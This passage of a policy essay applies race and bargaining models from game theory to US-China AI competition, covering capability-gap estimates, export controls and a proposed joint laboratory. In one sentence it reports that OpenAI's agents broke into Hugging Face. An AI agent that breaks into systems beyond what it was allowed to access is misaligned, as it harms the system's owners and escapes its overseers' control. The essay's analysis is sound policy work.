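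Washington and Beijing could design an AI agreement in the same way. They might limit only the largest training runs, which need data centres that satellites can see, and leave smaller runs unrestricted until inspection improves. IFP suggests using the new AI dialogue to prepare verification measures, and wants the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to run a programme modelled on Vela.

But an exclusion would be riskier for AI. Underground tests let the superpowers keep improving their weapons, but they didn't make atmospheric tests harder to detect. Small training runs produce more powerful models every year as methods improve, so an agreement that excluded them would eventually allow the models it was meant to prevent. Training is also harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which has no everyday purpose and leaves fallout that other countries can collect. A training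 run uses the same chips and electricity as ordinary business, and anyone can copy the finished model onto a few disks.

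## What follows if AI development is modelled as a race?

People who call AI development a race usually expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage, large enough to make cheating on an agreement worthwhile. But recklessness isn't always the best strategy in a race. Whether two competing governments can agree to be careful depends on whether each would rather win alone or have both sides take care, and on what each knows about the other's progress.

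### The prize and the finish line

Modelling AI development as a race means assuming that there is a prize, that whoever finishes first wins it, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. These assumptions fit a contest for permanent military superiority well, but they fit the sale of AI services poorly, because two companies can both grow and no sale decides the competition for good.

The strongest case for the race view rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, meaning one sufficient for "complete world domination". In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang on how a country might gain one. An AI system good enough at AI research would improve itself, and the improved version would do so faster, until no rival could close the gap. The leader might also use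 the system to cripple the other side's military command through cyberattacks. The start of this process no longer looks far-fetched, since Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code, but nobody has yet seen the later steps.

Wang himself is sceptical. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen replies that the wartime race for the bomb did matter, because the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one first. Coming second mattered much less in the Cold War.

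The disagreement is largely about how long a leader would need to turn better AI into an irreversible advantage. If it took only weeks, a four-month lead would be more than enough. If the leader first had to build weapons, train forces and rewrite its military plans, its rival would have comparable AI long before that work was done. The lead could also end in a day if someone stole the leader's model weights.

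### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American lead depend heavily on the measure. In March 2026, Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one (Caixin Global, 2026). A month later CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Both estimates can be right, because scores bunch together as models approach full marks, even if the weaker model took much longer to get there. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a study from an AI safety research programme, found gaps of between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric.

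Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's combined index of test results, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 called these estimates into question in July 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* noted that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI".

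Moonshot's own figures were more modest. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 12 wins for K3 over Claude Fable 5 and 19 over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Even those results probably overstate K3's performance, since SPAR found that developers in both countries report scores about five percentage points too high.

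Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking, the ability that matters most to the argument about decisive advantage. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 cases.

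The gap has nonetheless narrowed over the past two years. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), measured a gap of about 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 15% earlier in the year.

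The trend may since have turned. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, chip systems that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

Most recent estimates fall between two and nine months. They are based on models that outsiders can test, so they exclude models that laboratories use only internally.

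### Three games, and a fourth

In this model, each government can be either "fast" or "careful", which means testing its models thoroughly and waiting when one looks dangerous. Each pair of numbers below shows how the two governments rank an outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
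| **US fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to be fast while the other is careful. The United States does better by going fast whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if China is fast. China faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2, although both would get 3 if they were careful. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Proof that the rival is being careful wouldn't persuade either side to be careful too, because going fast would still give it the higher payoff.

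| Stag hunt | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a small animal alone. Here both governments like mutual care best, perhaps because a reckless victory could end in disaster. There are two equilibria, both careful and both fast, and each side's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If *p* is the chance that the other side is careful, then

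- being careful is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*;
- going fast is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Being careful is a government's better choice only if *p*, the probability that its rival will be careful too, is at least 50%. That figure treats the ranks of the outcomes as if they measured how good each outcome is. If being careful alone were a catastrophe worth −6 instead of 1, a government would need to be 89% sure that its rival would also be careful.

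| Chicken | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **US fast** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. The worst outcome is for both to go fast, so each side would give way if it were certain that the other wouldn't. In both equilibria, one side is fast and the other careful. With these payoffs, being careful is the better choice only if the rival is less than 50% likely to be careful, which is the reverse of the stag hunt. Reassurance can therefore backfire, because a government that convinces its rival it will be careful gives the rival a reason to speed up.

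All three games assume that both governments would rather both be careful than both rush. If they wouldn't, they are in deadlock and have nothing to agree on. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used deadlock payoffs in each round, with two unsafe players earning 2 each and two safe players only 1. But the risk of losing everything, *r*, accumulated over the race. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect 68(1 − *r*). Both therefore do better by being safe only if *r* is above about 13%. In September, both governments dismissed calls for a slowdown. Officials who sincerely think the danger is small are in deadlock, and better verification would not change their minds.

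### What each side knows about the other

The payoff tables treat speed as a simple choice, but in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Every team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is that team's safety level.

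A team gets 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds safely, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival therefore takes only a fifth of full precautions and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners because they expect to be behind. Teams that don't even know their own strength are the safest, since they can't tell whether a gamble would help them. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

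| Enmity and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More knowledge usually raises the danger. But in the third row, knowing each other's capability is safer than guessing, because rivals are less hostile and skill matters less.

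In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one side's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10. In a very decisive race a slight advantage settles everything, so close rivals drop their precautions to get it. In a less decisive race cutting corners buys little, and the main effect of openness is to show weak competitors that they have no chance. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6.

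They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had only four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. *Sputnik*, by contrast, showed that the Soviet Union was in fact slightly ahead in space, and Washington responded by speeding up its own delayed satellite programme.

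*Racing to the precipice* supports arguments both for and against access limits. Secrecy makes a race between bitter rivals somewhat safer, which favours closing models off. But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend reducing enmity by sharing technology and merging projects, and warn that secrecy can hinder trust. When enmity (*e*) is 1 and μ is 2, hiding capabilities cuts the risk from 42% to 33%, while halving enmity without secrecy cuts it to 23%. Limits that made the two governments more hostile could easily do more harm than good.

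Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that whether secrecy or openness is safer depends on how predictable AI progress is. If more compute reliably produces better models, the race is fairly decisive and secrecy may be safer, but if surprises like DeepSeek's R1 are common, the race is less decisive and openness is safer. They advise governments to consider sharing technology with weak competitors, the opposite of limiting access, so that those competitors have no need to race.

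Beijing's proposed limits would hide little about what these models can do. British and American testers measured K3's hacking ability before its weights were public, and the October draft leaves APIs open. Washington's restrictions on Mythos hide more. New information can also make the race look closer and then less close within a week, as it did with K3. The launch convinced many Americans that China had caught up, and the hacking tests then showed that it was still behind in one dangerous field.

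Both models start by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption fits AI poorly, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when no one had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. The risk rose because each side got less of the benefit of its own precautions.

### Which game are they playing?

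*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the formal case that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety therefore becomes less secure if the other keeps going, so both reduce safety to the minimum. The justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one.

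The weakness of this measure of security is that it leaves out accidents. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above are amounts, and that if either side goes fast, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Once that chance is above 25%, going fast against a careful rival is worth less than the 3 each side gets when both are careful, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If the chance of disaster is 30%, each side would still need to be about 78% sure that the other was being careful to be careful itself. If it is 50%, each would need to be only about 33% sure.

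*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that AI development is a stag hunt, because a race increases catastrophic risks and cooperation can reduce the danger of being dominated. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments depend on leaders believing in the danger of catastrophe, because a president who thinks the risk is 5% is in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the true risk is.

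Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, but by a different argument. They argue that a race is a contest for something only one side can enjoy, whereas anyone can run a DeepSeek model without depriving anyone else of it. Their "stag" is partly the prevention of mistakes, such as a crisis that escalates because each side overestimates the other, and partly the gains from trade.

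That argument works well for commercial AI. The strongest objection is that military superiority is relative, so two countries can't both have it, however many people share a model. A government may also prefer winning to sharing, even when a technology can be shared. And even if Babic and Wong have chosen the right game, one of its equilibria is both sides going fast, and two governments that distrust each other could stay there indefinitely.

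*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) accepts that the prize might be enormous but argues that if the race is close, both sides have reason to call it off. Its example is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel. If winning is worth 50, losing −100 and cancelling 0, running makes sense only for a runner with more than a two-thirds chance of winning.

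Some defenders of racing object that AI has momentum, because each step ahead makes the next one more valuable. Goldstein and Salib answer that momentum rewards a side already well ahead. When the two sides are level, the first steps bring little gain and the rival can match them.

The harder problem for their argument is cheating. In a close race a small secret effort could decide the outcome, so a truce would be most valuable when the temptation to break it was also greatest. They propose a jointly run laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else, and transparency about other top models. That would have been difficult in 2025 and is harder now that both governments are trying to keep their best technology at home. Both countries may also overestimate their chances, and if each government believes it is 70% likely to win, both will keep racing.

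*Racing to the precipice* supports Goldstein and Salib on one point. Rivals take the fewest precautions when they are close and know it, so an agreement matters more when the gap is narrow. If the American lead grows again, as Ahmed's report suggests it might, Washington will have less reason to want an agreement but will be able to take precautions on its own more easily.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race but argues that safety rules would hardly reduce the American lead. It estimates that proposed American rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while the United States has about ten times as much compute as China. On these figures, the United States could pay for safety and still train a model about 9.8 times the size of China's largest.

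The calculation works well for testing and disclosure, but it doesn't cover the waiting periods between models that Amodei proposed. It also assumes that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, which is longer than most measurements of the models have found.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, denies that there is a finish line. He argues that the leading model changes often and that the advantage goes to whoever puts AI to use across an economy or an army. American military certification can take more than a year, and he cites reports that planners of operations against Iran used a model 20 months old. A laboratory lead of a few months therefore matters little to forces that adopt models so late.

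Graylin thinks commerce resembles a repeated stag hunt and national security a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition helps because each side can reward cooperation and punish cheating. But this works only if each side can see what the other has done, which is hard with a secret training run, and only if there will always be another round. If one side gained a decisive advantage, there would be no further rounds. Graylin's case for cooperation on security therefore depends on his view that the race has no finish line, and self-improving AI is the development most likely to prove that view wrong.

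Defenders of the race view disagree about what winning means. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* contrasts Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks the survival of the free world depends on reaching AGI first, with David Sacks, who would consider the race won if the world ran on American technology. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The article also shows that the idea of a race has helped companies win contracts and resist regulation.

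Those interests are a good reason to check the claim, but they don't refute it. DeepSeek and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and they could reach it without a state plan. Transformer warns that the race story could become self-fulfilling. A Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that Washington's declared race for "global dominance" had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. In a stag hunt, such talk makes each side think the other is less likely to be careful, which can push both to go fast.

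Washington and Beijing are probably playing several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Warning each other about runaway agents fits the stag hunt, since neither government gains much by being the only one to stay silent. A standoff between AI-assisted forces near Taiwan would be closer to chicken. As long as both governments think the danger is remote, a limit on the largest training runs is at best a prisoner's dilemma and may be a deadlock.

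## What follows if AI development is modelled as a negotiation?

In a negotiation model, Washington and Beijing share some aims and disagree on others. Each can hurt the other, for instance by withholding chips or rare earths, and each can help, by trading or by warning of a runaway AI agent. If they can't agree on how to divide the gains from AI, they compete for them without restraint, which harms both. Some agreement should therefore leave both better off, and the question is why they might fail to reach one.

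### Dividing a prize

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) modelled armed conflict as a negotiation. War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would end with, and bargaining ought to make this possible.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, and the United States would win an unrestrained contest with probability *p*. The contest would cost the United States *a* and China *b*. On average it is then worth *p* − *a* to the United States and 1 − *p* − *b* to China. Since China keeps whatever the United States doesn't get, both prefer an agreement to the contest if the American share is between

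*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

If *p* is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.2 by competing, any American share between 0.4 and 0.8 leaves both better off than competing. If *p* rose to 0.7, the range would move up to 0.5–0.9 but stay just as wide, because its width depends only on those losses. A country that becomes stronger can demand more, but it has as much reason to settle as before.

Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of winning, so a government that values winning very highly has low costs in his sense, even if the contest would be ruinous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders who believe that will see almost any cost as small. If each side's cost were only 0.02, the range would shrink to 0.58–0.62, and a small misjudgement could lead to an offer outside it.

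The model makes three assumptions that Fearon considers mild: there is some true probability of winning, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the two can divide the prize. Under these conditions, rational states are never in deadlock, because there is always a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon also doubts that a stag hunt can explain a war, since two states that both prefer restraint could simply talk to each other. If he is right, governments that talk and still rush AI development must have some other reason, and he identifies two candidates: they keep secrets from each other, or nobody can enforce their promises.

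### When each side expects to win

Suppose Washington thinks *p* is 0.9, Beijing thinks it is 0.4, and the costs are still 0.2 each. Washington wants at least 0.7, but Beijing will offer at most 0.6, so no deal is possible. If the true figure is 0.6, both are turning down agreements that would leave them better off. In general, the range disappears when the two estimates differ by more than the combined costs.

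Each side gains by exaggerating its strength, which undermines the obvious remedy of sharing information. Fearon tested this by letting one state make an announcement, with no direct consequences for itself, before its rival decides how much to demand. In general the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, because a weak state would say the same thing as a strong one. A signal is informative only if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer wouldn't accept, as when a government mobilises troops or stakes its reputation.

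Demonstrating an advantage can also destroy it, because the rival may learn how to counter it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could have corrected Russia's mistake only by revealing how it planned to win, which would have helped Russia prepare. A laboratory with a powerful unreleased hacking model would face the same problem, since demonstrating the model would strengthen its government's bargaining position but might also show the rival which software to fix.

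*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies a similar argument to inspections. It cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who see the conflict between transparency and military secrecy as a main reason that arms control treaties fail. The more closely a technology is integrated with a country's other activities, the more an inspection reveals, which makes arms control harder for AI.

Inspections wouldn't settle every disagreement. Two governments could agree that the American lead is six months and still disagree about how much of an advantage that gives. Fearon attributes that kind of dispute to the limits of human reasoning, since both sides have the same facts. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent bargained hard.

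### When power is about to shift

A deal can also fail when both sides have full information, if one expects to become much stronger. Suppose the prize arrives in ten yearly instalments of 0.1, with *p* at 0.6 and costs of 0.2 as before. An immediate contest is worth 0.2 to China. Washington promises China 0.3 of the total, which both prefer to a contest.

A year later, better AI has raised the American chance of winning to 0.95. The remaining nine years are worth 0.9, so a contest would now bring China 0.05 × 0.9 − 0.2, or −0.155. Washington could keep the full 0.9 and China would have to accept it, so China can count on at most the first year's 0.1. It does better to start the contest at the outset for 0.2, although both sides preferred the original promise. If Washington always took as much as it could, even a rise in *p* from 0.6 to just over 0.67 would break the deal.

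This can happen even if neither side is dishonest or greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining state acts because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, and that it may not expect an attack. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia had reason to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger, so there was little point in making it.

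For AI, "starting the contest" could mean abandoning precautions, stealing weights or cutting off supplies. It isn't clear which country should fear decline, because by Rhodium's estimates the American lead in compute could either shrink or grow by 2030. If each government thought the other was gaining, both would have a reason to hurry.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it won't use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. This is the reverse of the problem in Fearon's crises, where states try to show that they are willing to fight. The rival can't observe the state's intentions, and an aggressive state would offer the same reassurances.

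### Where AI strains the model

Fearon assumes that fighting is itself a loss for both sides, which is reasonable because few states enjoy war. AI development brings in money, better medicine and better weapons along the way, so a government may see an unrestrained race as a benefit even if it doesn't win. The range of deals both sides would accept can then vanish, even if they agree on each side's odds of winning. This is the deadlock from the race model, and it can't be ruled out for AI.

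The value of leading in AI is also unknown. It might be lasting military superiority or a few profitable years for some software companies, and the two governments may be bargaining over different things.

The risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides makes agreement easier. Suppose an unrestrained contest has a 30% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize, and an agreement would prevent it. The contest is then worth 0.7 times each side's chance of winning, minus that side's costs. The table shows how this changes the range.

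| What the two governments believe | Least Washington accepts | Most Beijing offers | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put *p* at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Washington says 0.9, Beijing 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Both say 0.6, but each gains 0.1 from racing itself | 0.7 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.9 and 0.4, and both expect a 30% chance of disaster | 0.43 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0.9 and 0.4, and only Beijing expects it | 0.7 | 0.78 | Yes, on Washington's terms |

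In the last row, Beijing's fear makes a deal possible, but Beijing has to make concessions to get it. A government that worries about losing control of AI therefore has a reason to sound less worried than it is. Both governments dismissed calls for a slowdown in September. They may have been sincere, but in this model they would have a motive to dismiss those calls even if they were worried.

Fearon also treats each state as a single decision-maker. But the US administration was divided over how to regulate advanced chip sales when the November chip rule came out, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A deal that suits the president may not suit Congress, and companies outside both governments' negotiating teams build most of the models.

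Fearon doubts that states often fail to reach agreement because a prize can't be divided. They can add payments, take turns or draw lots, as Sicilian Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over apparently indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. A decisive military advantage looks like such a prize. Washington and Beijing could in principle draw lots for leadership in AI, but neither would trust the other to accept the result.

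### What access limits do in a negotiation

An access limit can serve as a bargaining chip if the other side would make concessions to have it lifted. China's rare-earth controls work this way because American manufacturers need the metals. Limits on access to Chinese model weights give Beijing less leverage. American startups and researchers would miss the models, but part of the Trump administration has been trying to discourage their use and would hardly make concessions to get more of them.

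Beijing could also use a limit on foreign access to signal its resolve. Making its own companies give up foreign users would show that it was willing to bear losses over AI, which a less determined government might not be. But the October draft offers automatic licences for open releases and does not restrict API sales. The companies would lose so little that the draft gives Washington little evidence of Beijing's resolve.

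American chip controls mainly improve Washington's position if talks fail. AsiaOne credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. In the model, a better fallback raises *p* and entitles Washington to a larger share. But if the controls make Beijing expect a growing American lead, they also create the commitment problem, because Beijing has to consider whether Washington would still keep a promise in two years. A government that wants both leverage and an agreement would have to pair its controls with some limit on how it will use the advantage.

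Access limits can also prevent deals by keeping each side ignorant of the other's strength. In Fearon's model, hidden capabilities can lead the two sides to estimate their relative strength so differently that no offer satisfies both. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, however, hiding capabilities often makes bitter rivals more careful. Bessent came close to Fearon's view in September, when he told reporters it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Washington was still keeping Mythos from foreign testers at the time.

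China's draft would add little to this ignorance because it leaves APIs open. Models that companies use only internally add more to it, and laboratories in both countries can keep those models secret without export controls.

### Trade, chips and rare earths

If the two sides can't agree on AI alone, they can still reach a deal when one side adds something that the other values more. Suppose Washington wants an AI share of at least 0.7 and Beijing will offer at most 0.6. Beijing then adds a secure supply of rare earths, which is worth 0.2 to Washington and 0.05 to Beijing. Washington can now accept an AI share as low as 0.5, and Beijing can offer up to 0.55.

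Washington kept chips out of the September talks, although Stanciuc describes them as the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Washington may have excluded them because a country that receives chips becomes a stronger negotiator next time. In Fearon's account of the Winter War, Finland had a similar concern in 1939. It refused to give Stalin some tiny islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more.

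Fearon adds that this problem is serious only if the smallest possible concession changes the odds a lot. Washington can sell chips in small batches and stop if Beijing breaks its word. It can't do that with model weights, which are transferred all at once and can't be taken back. If the governments ever trade access for restraint, chips would therefore be much easier to use than models.

Rare earths show how a bargaining chip normally works. Beijing suspended its October 2025 controls on them within the month. When Stanciuc wrote in September, that suspension and the tariff truce were both due to end on November 10, 2026. The truce now runs until January 10, and *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) described a minerals deadline as still looming on November 17. Short deadlines are uncomfortable for companies, but they let each side withdraw its concession soon if the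 other cheats.

They also keep the same people meeting. After the September talks, Bessent said officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). A negotiator who expects to be back in three months has a reputation to protect, which can make their promises more believable.

Repeated dealings don't help if one side could win for good. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Unlike a dead gunslinger, a country that loses a round over tariffs can retaliate, so habits of cooperation in trade may not carry over to the most dangerous part of AI.

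Linkage also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, so the two governments have good reason to leave the incident channel out of any linkage.

### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal for dividing the benefits of AI. A leading American company and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into a lab called something like "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into the lab, so that it had the best researchers and the most compute in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions that suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would split the compute for running the models roughly equally.

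They prefer this to arms reductions because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, whereas a country that gives up AI loses the medical research along with the weapons. A promise to share models wouldn't work either, because each side could hand over an inferior version and keep a better one secret.

The proposal for a joint laboratory addresses shifts in power by giving both countries every new model on the same day. Neither would pull ahead, so neither would have to fear facing worse terms in a few years. But this works only if the laboratory stays ahead of everyone else. A government that secretly kept back its best researchers and a large data centre could overtake the laboratory while still receiving everything it produced.

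It would also be hard to persuade Washington to accept an equal split. A half share falls within the range of 0.4 to 0.8 in the first example, but it would be too small if Washington thought its chance of winning was 0.9 and wanted at least 0.7. Because the United States has a large lead in compute, it would probably have to supply far more than half of the machines and then give up half of their use. Goldstein and Salib would answer that in return the United States avoids a race it might lose, but this would persuade only people who think it might lose.

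The partners would also have to decide where to put the laboratory. The host country could seize the machines, but splitting them between two countries would make it slower and harder to train a single large model. An order like the one Washington issued in June on Fable and Mythos would lock the Chinese half of the staff out of their own model, and Beijing's reported travel curbs could keep them from reaching the laboratory.

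### Which model fits 2026 better?

The two models make different predictions about several events of 2026, though often less different than their supporters suggest.

| Event | A race predicts | A negotiation predicts | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing proposes controls three weeks after agreeing to a dialogue | Controls when the technology becomes valuable, whatever diplomats are doing | Controls timed for talks, with a hint of what would lift them | Race, slightly |
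| The draft exempts APIs | Closure, if the prize is security; openness, if it is customers | Openness, with closure held in reserve | Neither |
| Washington tightens chip rules three days before a summit | Closing a loophole regardless of the date | Pressure before a meeting, or delay to protect it | Race, slightly |
| The two sides agree to talks without definitions | Talk that limits nobody | A first step that postpones the hard questions | Neither |

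Chan (2026) pointed out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the October draft came as the AI talks were making progress. If Beijing had meant the draft as leverage, it would have helped to tell Washington what it wanted in return. Instead, the commerce ministry presented the revision as routine, and had begun work on it months earlier, as Chinese models were becoming worth guarding. Still, automatic licences are an odd thing to offer in a race, and Beijing could easily change the draft if bargaining starts later.

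The API exemption is inconsistent with a race in which China tries to keep every advantage from its rivals. It fits a race for customers, and also a negotiation in which China holds a stronger threat in reserve. The simplest explanation, which requires neither the race model nor the negotiation model, is that APIs earn money and leave the weights in China.

The November chip rule is weak evidence for the negotiation model, because there is no sign that Washington offered to relax it, and in September Washington had refused to discuss chips at all. Supporters of the model could point to the rule's date, and Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026) reports that the National Security Council directed its release. The rule also gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards, according to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On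 AI Chip Loophole*. Such discretion is useful in bargaining because it lets officials relax a rule without repealing it.

Beijing's response was also milder than would be expected in a race. Stan wrote that it vowed "necessary measures", but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick did delay action against Megaspeed to avoid a blow-up with Beijing, as Trump suggested, then concern for the wider relationship slowed a chip control that Washington would have hurried in a race.

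The vagueness of the AI talks is the least useful evidence, because governments would leave out details whether they only wanted to look responsible or had barely started to negotiate. As of November 17, public statements still left out who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

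A race model, in which each government cares only about getting ahead, does not easily explain why both want the channel. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that shared vulnerability makes such a channel self-enforcing, because neither government benefits from an AI disaster in the other country. This argument is probably too optimistic about accidents that embarrass the country reporting them, but shared vulnerability explains the agreement better than rivalry does.

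Four events are too few to show which model is right. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but can't explain why it breaks out in one case and not another, which is close to random. Similarly, even the right model of AI development wouldn't predict which month a ministry publishes a draft.

A model that combines competition over capability with negotiation over risk fits the record better than competition or negotiation alone. Xiao recommends separating the two in *Beyond the AI Race*, and the governments have largely done so. They restrict chips and company sales without offering to ease those restrictions in return for safety measures, and they discuss accidents, misuse and human control without mentioning chips. In trade, by contrast, they have gone back and forth over tariffs and rare earths, much as Fearon's model would suggest.

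The separation works only while neither side has to give up capability to manage a risk. Exchanging warnings doesn't require that, but slowing the largest training runs would. Withholding a model that finds software flaws would too, since the same ability protects one country's networks and threatens the other's. If the description is right, the two countries should keep reaching agreements on warnings and test methods but not on training limits. A deal that exchanged chips for a limit on training would prove it wrong and be the best evidence yet for the negotiation model.

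## Would pressure or exchange get Beijing to agree to more?

Nobody has yet shown that either would. Washington kept chips out of the September AI talks, and there is no public record of it offering to relax its chip controls in return for a safety commitment. Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while those controls were in force. Some American analysts would tighten the controls until Beijing feels it has to negotiate, others would offer to loosen them, and others would leave bargaining out of the talks.

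### Tightening controls while talking about safety

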